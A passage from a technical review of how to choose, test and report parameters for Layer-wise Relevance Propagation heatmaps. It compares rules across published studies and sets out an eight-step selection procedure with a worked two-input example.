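Except on the needle, the ε-rule and the γ-rule scored much higher than the other rules. The highest-scoring node was a signal node in every graph under these two rules, but in only 60 to 64% of graphs under the others. Spreading relevance evenly would put 0.42 on the signal nodes of a pathway or cascade, so α1β0 was not far above chance. Higgins and colleagues do not state which α and β they used for the αβ-rule.

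Part of the α1β0 result may come from its implementation, which sets negative inputs to zero before dividing the relevance. The signal nodes have positive values in one class and negative values in the other, so in the negative class they can lose most of their relevance at the first layer. Because the two classes are equally common, a rule that finds the signal in nearly every positive graph but seldom in a negative one would be right slightly more than half of the time, which is roughly the observed result. The original αβ-rule uses the sign of the contribution instead, so it would keep a negative input with a negative weight.

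The winner may also not be the best choice for a network of a different depth. With a small ε, the ε-rule is close to LRP-0, and three layers may be too few for LRP-0's noise to appear. On the much deeper VGG-16, LRP-0 had the lowest localisation score of all the rules Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested.

The network may also not have learned the planted signal, which is ground truth only for the data. In a separate comparison of attribution methods, Higgins and colleagues used a network that solved the needle task perfectly, and the ε-rule put 65% of the total absolute relevance on the right node. In the comparison of rules, the same rule put 16% there on the same task, with a network that was only 80% accurate. If the less accurate network partly relied on noise, a faithful heatmap would have to mark that noise, and the benchmark would count this as an error.

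Results on real data also call for caution, because two methods that nearly tied on small graphs behaved differently on a large one. On the small graphs with planted hubs, the ε-rule scored 0.92 and Integrated Gradients 0.93, again ignoring signs. Higgins and colleagues then trained a network to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, and compared the average relevance near four known cancer genes with the average elsewhere. Around the gene *ESR1*, relevance was 2.9 times as high as elsewhere under the ε-rule and 10.7 times as high under Integrated Gradients. Around *BRCA1*, the ratios were 0.64 and 4.4. The low ratio for *BRCA1* does not prove that the ε-rule failed, because the network may not need that gene to recognise a tumour.

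### Automated search

Once a score exists, a program can try many settings and keep the one that scores best. Pahde and colleagues did this for the γ-rule on VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided the network into four groups (the lower, middle and upper convolutional layers, and the fully connected layers) and tried six values of γ from 0 to 10 in each. They ran every combination with and without canonisation, for a total of 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 settings.

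Canonisation merges batch normalisation layers with their neighbours. After training, batch normalisation rescales and shifts a neuron's sum by fixed amounts, so the merge leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The heatmaps can still change, because LRP divides relevance once instead of twice.

Pahde and colleagues found no setting that was best on every score. Robustness, which measures how little a heatmap changes when the input changes slightly, depended most on γ in the lowest layers, while class sensitivity depended most on γ in the fully connected layers. A high γ in the lowest layers helped with pixel flipping, localisation and sparseness, but the best combination was otherwise different for each of these scores. They plot each effect as a curve averaged over all settings of the other layers. This averaging can hide interactions like the one on Pascal VOC, where the best β depended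 on the rule in the first layer.

In the TU Berlin master's thesis *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bermúdez Schettino (2022) also looked for the best-scoring LRP parameters, using pixel flipping and the area under the resulting curve as criteria. Bermúdez Schettino concludes that the choice of score and the way of drawing the heatmap significantly affect the explanations, and that users should define their requirements case by case.

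Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, searched a continuous range instead of a few fixed values. They gave every layer of VGG-16 its own α, with β = α − 1, or in other runs its own ε between 0 and 1. Their algorithm draws 100 random settings, shifts the next draw towards the best ones, and repeats this up to 300 times. They tuned on 64 photographs from ImageNet and ran separate searches for three targets:

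| Target | LRP-0 | αβ-rule, tuned | ε-rule, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.086 | 1.46 | 0.058 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.492 | 0.670 | 0.723 |
| Average sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.273 | 0.852 |

The apparently large gains are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. Their formula for sparseness divides the sum of the absolute scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. That ratio is at least 1 and is larger for diffuse heatmaps, so it cannot have produced the values in the table. The tuned ε-rule also has a lower faithfulness than LRP-0, although the search could have nearly reproduced LRP-0 by choosing a tiny ε.

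LRP-0 is the only untuned LRP rule in their comparison. Since α1β0 is already more stable than LRP-0 in deep networks, α1β0 or a standard composite might have given some of the improvement without any search. They also tried searching over composites, but found them hard to tune because there were so many combinations.

Even if calculated correctly, faithfulness correlation would be a poor test of whether the signs in a heatmap are right. The test removes random sets of pixels and correlates the resulting logits with the relevance of the removed pixels. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a heatmap with every sign reversed gets the same score as the original.

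### When the target shapes the explanation

Choosing parameters to maximise a score can produce heatmaps that appear to confirm the score's assumption, even when it is false. Suppose that a network takes 70% of its evidence for "horse" from a copyright tag, and that three LRP settings put 30%, 45% and 60% of the positive relevance inside a box around the horse. The first setting is right, but the third has the best localisation score, and its heatmap makes the network appear to rely mainly on the horse. If the third setting also scored highest on new photographs, testing all three there would not reveal the error. Covering the tag and the horse in turn would reveal it, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues did with objects and backgrounds.

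In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang and colleagues got heatmaps that marked broad regions when they tuned the αβ-rule for faithfulness or low sensitivity, and heatmaps that marked the outlines of objects in sharp red and blue when they tuned it for sparseness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the outlines offer insight into the network, which may recognise objects by their contours. But all these heatmaps describe the same VGG-16, and the outlines appeared only when the search rewarded concentrated relevance. To test whether the network uses contours, one could blur them and see whether the prediction changes.

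Tamajka, Vesely and Simko, in *Optimizing Post-hoc Explainability Algorithm for Finding Faithful and Understandable Explanations*, include people's expectations in the score they optimize. Their search moves a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far, rewarding both a high AOPC and relevance in the regions where people expect it. The AOPC part limits how far a heatmap can depart from the network's behaviour. But between two settings with the same AOPC, the search favours the one that better matches expectations, as a researcher choosing by eye would.

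### When scores disagree

Pahde and colleagues' results for VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs, with canonisation, show how much the choice of parameters depends on the score. Here, α1β0 means Excitation Backprop. The other two columns are composites, one built around α2β1 and the other combining the ε-rule with α1β0.

| Score | α1β0 | α2β1 composite | ε and α1β0 composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping with blurred regions (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
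| Rank accuracy (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mass accuracy (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Similarity to the heatmap for a random class (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Each column is best, or tied for best, on at least two scores. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the scores measure different properties, and a stable heatmap need not be class-sensitive. But rank accuracy and mass accuracy disagree even though both measure localisation with the same boxes. The α2β1 composite is last on one and first on the other.

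Suppose, for example, that an image has six pixels, three of them inside the box. A sparse heatmap gives the pixels inside the box scores of 8, 0 and 0 and those outside 1, 1 and 0. Its mass accuracy is 8/10, but only one of its top three pixels is in the box, so its rank accuracy is 1/3. A diffuse heatmap with scores of 2, 2 and 2 inside and 1.5, 1.5 and 1 outside has a lower mass accuracy, 6/10, but a perfect rank accuracy. Mass accuracy ranks the sparser rule higher, so the choice of score partly determines how diffuse the winning heatmap will be.

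Counting negative relevance can also change a comparison. On the planted hubs, the αβ-rule and α1β0 both put 59% of their positive relevance on the signal nodes. When Higgins and colleagues ignored signs, the αβ-rule rose to 84%, while α1β0 stayed at 59%. Even scores for the same property can conflict. In a master's thesis, Wagner (2024) compared heatmaps before and after small image changes designed to fool the network. LRP with α = 1 did worst overall, but the methods' scores varied with the measure of similarity.

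Improving one score does not always worsen another. When Zhang and colleagues optimized faithfulness and sparseness together, they reached 1.44 and 0.672, almost the same as the best values from separate searches. If that result still holds after their formulas are corrected, some pairs of goals may be compatible.

Rankings can also reverse after canonisation, which changes how batch normalisation layers are handled but leaves the network's outputs the same. On EfficientNet-B0, a more recent image classifier than VGG-16, Pahde and colleagues found that the α2β1 composite had the best pixel-flipping score before canonisation, with 0.29 against 0.28 for the other composite and 0.24 for α1β0. After canonisation it had the worst, with 0.20 against 0.30 and 0.27 respectively. A reader therefore needs to know how the software handled these layers before relying on the score of any LRP setting.

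## A procedure for choosing and reporting the parameters

The procedure has eight steps. Researchers have tried most of them separately, but not as a sequence. The procedure cannot identify the correct heatmap, but it makes it harder to choose a setting just because its heatmap looks right. It also separates findings about the network from findings that depend on the setting.

### 1. State the question

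The right heatmap depends on whether the user wants to know only what supports the output or also what opposes it. A user who wants to know both needs negative scores with the right signs, which rules out using α1β0 in every layer. A user interested only in support can hide negative relevance in the finished heatmap. That interest does not automatically justify α1β0, because in a deep network the rule can show an opposing input as support.

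The user also has to decide which output to explain. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* examines how language models predict singular or plural verbs, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", and explains the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. A heatmap for "are" alone could also include evidence that some verb comes next, which doesn't explain why the model gave "are" a higher logit than "is".

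### 2. Start from a rule that suits the architecture

Transformers, unlike convolutional networks, require a choice about how LRP treats attention weights. In an attention layer, each word or image patch takes a weighted average of information from the others, and the network computes the weights from the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two options. Some LRP rules treat the attention weights as constants and pass relevance only through the information being averaged. A variant called AttnLRP also passes relevance back through the calculation of the weights.

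| Architecture | Starting rule |
|---|---|
| Convolutional image classifier | LRP-0 or a very small ε in the fully connected layers, αβ-rule or γ-rule in the convolutional layers |
| Transformer language model | ε-rule with a very small ε; try both constant attention and AttnLRP |
| Vision transformer | γ-rule with γ = 0.25, or 0.05 in deep stacks of convolutions; constant attention |

The first row follows the composites that Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested and the settings in Montavon's programming guide. The second follows the advice on text in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

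That study also shows why a starting rule needs testing on the model being explained. It used about 29,000 sentences and counted how often the verb's subject was among the two tokens (words or word fragments) with the most relevance. On Llama-3.2-1B, from 2024, the subject was among them in 88% of sentences with AttnLRP and 69% with constant attention. On GPT2-small, from 2019, constant attention did slightly better, with 74% against 71%. The researchers could not explain the difference between the model families.

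More recently, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) replaced AttnLRP with a constant-attention rule in STATE, a model of gene activity in single cells, and the gene rankings hardly changed. The rank correlations were 0.999 and 0.946 in two versions of the comparison.

The values for vision transformers come from *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks that mix attention with convolutions or merge neighbouring patches. Holding the attention weights constant preserved 82% of the relevance in its tests, compared with 29% for AttnLRP's treatment of the weights. On one standard vision transformer, AttnLRP's treatment located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. *HiLRP* holds the weights constant because the aim was to produce scores that add up to the logit.

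Nishankar and colleagues describe γ as a trade-off between visual quality and the balance between positive and negative relevance. A user who wants to see opposing evidence should therefore also try values below 0.25. Very large values are risky on transformers, since Binder and colleagues found γ = 1000 less stable than gradient times input on one transformer.

### 3. Fix the selection criterion in advance

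Before looking at the heatmaps they plan to interpret, researchers should write down the candidate settings, the score they will use to choose between them, and how they will handle a tie. Different scores often rank different settings highest, so someone who has already seen the heatmaps can usually find a score that puts their preferred setting first.

The score has to fit the question. For example, a localisation score that ignores negative relevance cannot help someone who wants to see opposing evidence.

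Researchers can test the score by applying it to heatmaps that contain no information about the network. One score in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* required positive relevance on the subject of the sentence and zero or negative relevance on every other token. Random relevance scored 0.50 and the LRP variants scored between 0.23 and 0.45, so choosing a setting by this score would have favored random relevance over LRP. The paper concluded that the score's assumption about signs was wrong.

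Nishankar and colleagues found a similar weakness in the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. On photographs of large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the frame scored close to the maximum. Faithfulness correlation failed because their networks were so robust that hiding an important region hardly changed the prediction, which made the scores of all methods indistinguishable from noise.

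They relied instead on conservation and on rank agreement with Shapley values, which they estimated for segments in 50 images by adding the segments in 64 random orders. Agreement with these values is the more useful criterion for choosing a parameter, because many poor heatmaps also conserve relevance. But checking conservation can reveal faults that aren't visible in a heatmap. When they extended an earlier set of rules to five newer architectures, the relevance fell to zero or grew severalfold, yet the heatmaps still located the objects.

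### 4. Select on separate data

The final analysis should use different inputs from those used to choose the setting. Otherwise the heatmaps are weak evidence about the network, as in the hippocampus example. With medical data, the two sets of inputs should come from different patients, since two scans of one person are very similar.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* applies this principle to testing. The researchers ranked genes by their relevance in one set of cells, then masked the top genes in other cells. A ranking that only fitted chance features of the first set would do badly on the second.

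Using separate data does not correct a biased criterion, such as one that rewards relevance on the horse when the network uses the copyright tag. Researchers who need correct signs can do part of the selection on an artificial task with known contributions, such as the squares and circles task. The network trained on that task should be similar in architecture and depth to the one being explained, because LRP-0's noise and α1β0's insensitivity to the class both grow with depth.

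### 5. Test class sensitivity

For a classifier, researchers should compute heatmaps for the predicted class, the runner-up and a random class, and correlate the signed relevance scores between them. This test needs no correct heatmap, and it can eliminate a rule before researchers tune it. A correlation near 1 means the setting can't show why the network preferred one class to another. A correlation near −1 may mean only that a negative logit reversed the signs of an otherwise identical heatmap.

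Differences between logits need separate treatment. Under LRP-0, the heatmap for "dog minus cat" is the exact negative of the one for "cat minus dog", so the two should have a correlation of −1. Comparing "dog minus cat" with "dog minus horse" is more informative.

If a setting fails, the first thing to try is a rule that keeps more negative relevance near the output. In the parameter search by Pahde and colleagues, class sensitivity depended most on γ in the fully connected layers. This step does not apply to a network with a single output, such as one that forecasts temperature.

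### 6. Delete inputs to check disputed signs

The heatmaps from the remaining settings may still differ on whether a region supports or opposes the output. The researcher can remove that region, rerun the network and see whether the output falls or rises. This test takes one forward pass per region and does not depend on any LRP rule.

The result can depend on what replaces the region, so it is worth trying at least two replacements, such as a blurred copy and the average colour. If the results have opposite signs, the researcher should report the sign as unresolved.

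Deletion can also miss inputs that duplicate each other. If a photograph contains two copyright tags and either is enough for the classifier, their effect appears only when both are deleted together. In networks as robust as the ones Nishankar and colleagues studied, deleting a single region may change the output too little to determine the sign of the region's effect.

### 7. Sweep the parameter

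A sweep repeats the analysis over a range of settings. The two-input network in which α1β0 made an opposing input appear supportive is small enough to sweep by hand. Both inputs equal 1, so A = x₁ + 3x₂ = 4, B = 2x₁ = 2, and the output is A − B = 2.

The output neuron receives contributions of 4 from A and −2 from B. The αβ-rule therefore gives A a relevance of 2(1 + β) and B a relevance of −2β. Neither A nor B has a negative contribution, so with the node-wise repair each passes on exactly the relevance it received. A passes a quarter to x₁ and three quarters to x₂, and B passes everything to x₁:

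x₁: 0.5(1 + β) − 2β = 0.5 − 1.5β

x₂: 1.5(1 + β) = 1.5 + 1.5β

| β | 0 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −2.5 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 1.875 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 4.5 |

x₂ supports the output at every β, but the sign of x₁ flips at β = 1/3. Deletion settles the dispute: the output rises without x₁, so x₁ opposes it.

The γ-rule gives x₁ a score of (γ − 1) / (1 + 2γ), which is negative for γ below 1 and positive above it. Under both rules, x₁ gets the wrong sign when the setting gives inhibition too little weight.

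The range of the sweep matters as much as the number of settings. Someone who tried only β values from 0 to 0.3 would find that x₁ supports the output at every setting. A sweep should include α1β0 and at least one setting that keeps negative contributions at their actual size, such as LRP-0. For a composite strategy, it should also vary the layer where one rule replaces another.

### 8. Report what survives, or name the setting

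Without giving β, a researcher can report that x₂ supports this network's output and has a larger absolute score than x₁. The score of x₂ doubles between β = 0 and β = 1, so any statement of its size must include β. The researcher should base the claim that x₁ opposes the output on the deletion test and note that the αβ-rule agrees only for β above 1/3. Böhle and colleagues similarly published their hippocampus correlations for all five values of β.

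Agreement across settings is weak evidence that a score is right, because the settings may share a bias. Suppose that B computes 0.5x₁ instead of 2x₁, so the output is 3.5. Deleting x₁ now lowers the output to 3, so x₁ supports the output. But the αβ-rule still gives x₁ a negative score at every β above 1/3, because the share it assigns to B does not depend on the size of B's contribution. A researcher who tried β = 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would get the wrong sign each time. The γ-rule gives x₁ a positive score at every γ, so adding it to the sweep would reveal the problem.

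Different LRP rules can share biases on trained networks too. Sixt and colleagues found that α1β0 and α2β1 both lose most of the information about where the relevance started, so their heatmaps may agree because both show a pattern from the lower layers. For the same reason, the nearly identical gene rankings from the STATE model show that the treatment of attention mattered little there, but they don't show that the rankings were correct. A sweep is more convincing if it includes rules that work differently and a test, such as deletion, that doesn't use LRP.

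### Relative LRP, a rule without parameters

Nyiri and Gibaru tried to make such tuning unnecessary. In a fully connected layer, their relative LRP computes

Rⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖRₖ,

where n is the number of neurons in the lower layer. The rule keeps negative contributions and avoids the small denominators that produce extreme shares.

The main evidence for relative LRP comes from a classifier of cats and dogs built on VGG-16. The experiment kept only the 15% of input values with the highest relevance in each test image and set the rest to zero. With relative LRP, the classifier was still right for 81% of the images, compared with 62% for the best of the other LRP rules and about 50% for guessing. On ResNet-50, the ε-rule produced numbers too large for the computer to handle unless ε was above 1, while relative LRP worked and beat the αβ-rule.

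The comparison left out some strong competitors, namely α1β0 and composite strategies. It tested the αβ rule only with α2β1 and with α = 0.5, β = −0.5, and the second setting gives positive relevance to inhibiting inputs. The test images were also mostly black, so the classifier may have responded to the shapes of the remaining patches.

The scores sum to the output only up to a factor, so they can't serve as shares of the logit. In ResNets, the rule has to rescale the two branches of each block before adding them, which brings back division by sums that may be small. Nyiri and Gibaru left attention layers to future work.

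Relative LRP has another difficulty in the two-input network. If x₂ is connected to B with a weight of zero, the rule gives A a relevance of 4 and B a relevance of −2. Then x₁ gets (1 × 4 + 2 × (−2)) / 2 = 0, and x₂ gets (3 × 4) / 2 = 6. The opposition from x₁ disappears because the rule multiplies by relevances that already contain the activations, so the more active neuron A counts for more. If the zero-weight connection is left out, the general version of the formula, which counts connections, gives −2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. The network computes the same output in both cases, so the results of a rule without parameters can still depend on how the network is written down.

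Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) tested an activation-dependent version of the αβ-rule that also needs no tuning. It sets α to each neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, it had the highest faithfulness score of the rules they tested. But it can turn inhibition into positive relevance, so its high score doesn't guarantee correct signs.

### What to put in the methods section

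Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attribution methods, which divide a prediction into scores for its inputs. They offer it as a proposal, not as a standard that the field has agreed on. The items fall into three groups:

- **The question:** the model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores were processed for display; the baseline, if the method compares the input with one.
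- **The method:** how the method represents missing features; the path or sampling scheme; which mathematical properties the method satisfies; the approximation error and random seeds.
- **The evidence:** a randomization test; one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; the known failures that could affect the study.

Several items suit other methods better than LRP, which has no sampling scheme and usually no explicit baseline. None of the ten directly covers the LRP rule, so a researcher who followed only the numbered items could leave out β. A separate table in the survey adds "the propagation rule" for methods that work backwards through the network. Given the objections from Binder and colleagues, the randomization test should be used only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank settings.

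For an LRP study, the methods section should state:

- the question, the class, and whether the heatmap explains a logit, a probability or a difference between logits;
- the rule and parameter values for every layer, including the sign convention for β and the scale of ε;
- the treatment of biases, batch normalisation, attention, shortcut connections and neurons without negative contributions, along with the software version;
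- the sum of the input relevances as a fraction of the output;
- the candidate settings, the selection criterion and the data used for selection, and whether the researchers fixed them before seeing the final heatmaps;
- the results of the class-sensitivity test, the deletions (with the replacement values) and the sweep;
- how the scores became colours, including the treatment of colour channels, limits, thresholds and smoothing.

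These details also help when two groups get different heatmaps from the same network. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both groups explained the same output with the same features, then comparing baselines and approximation errors. The groups should report a real disagreement between methods only if these match. With LRP, they should also compare the rules used at each layer and how each group handled batch normalisation.
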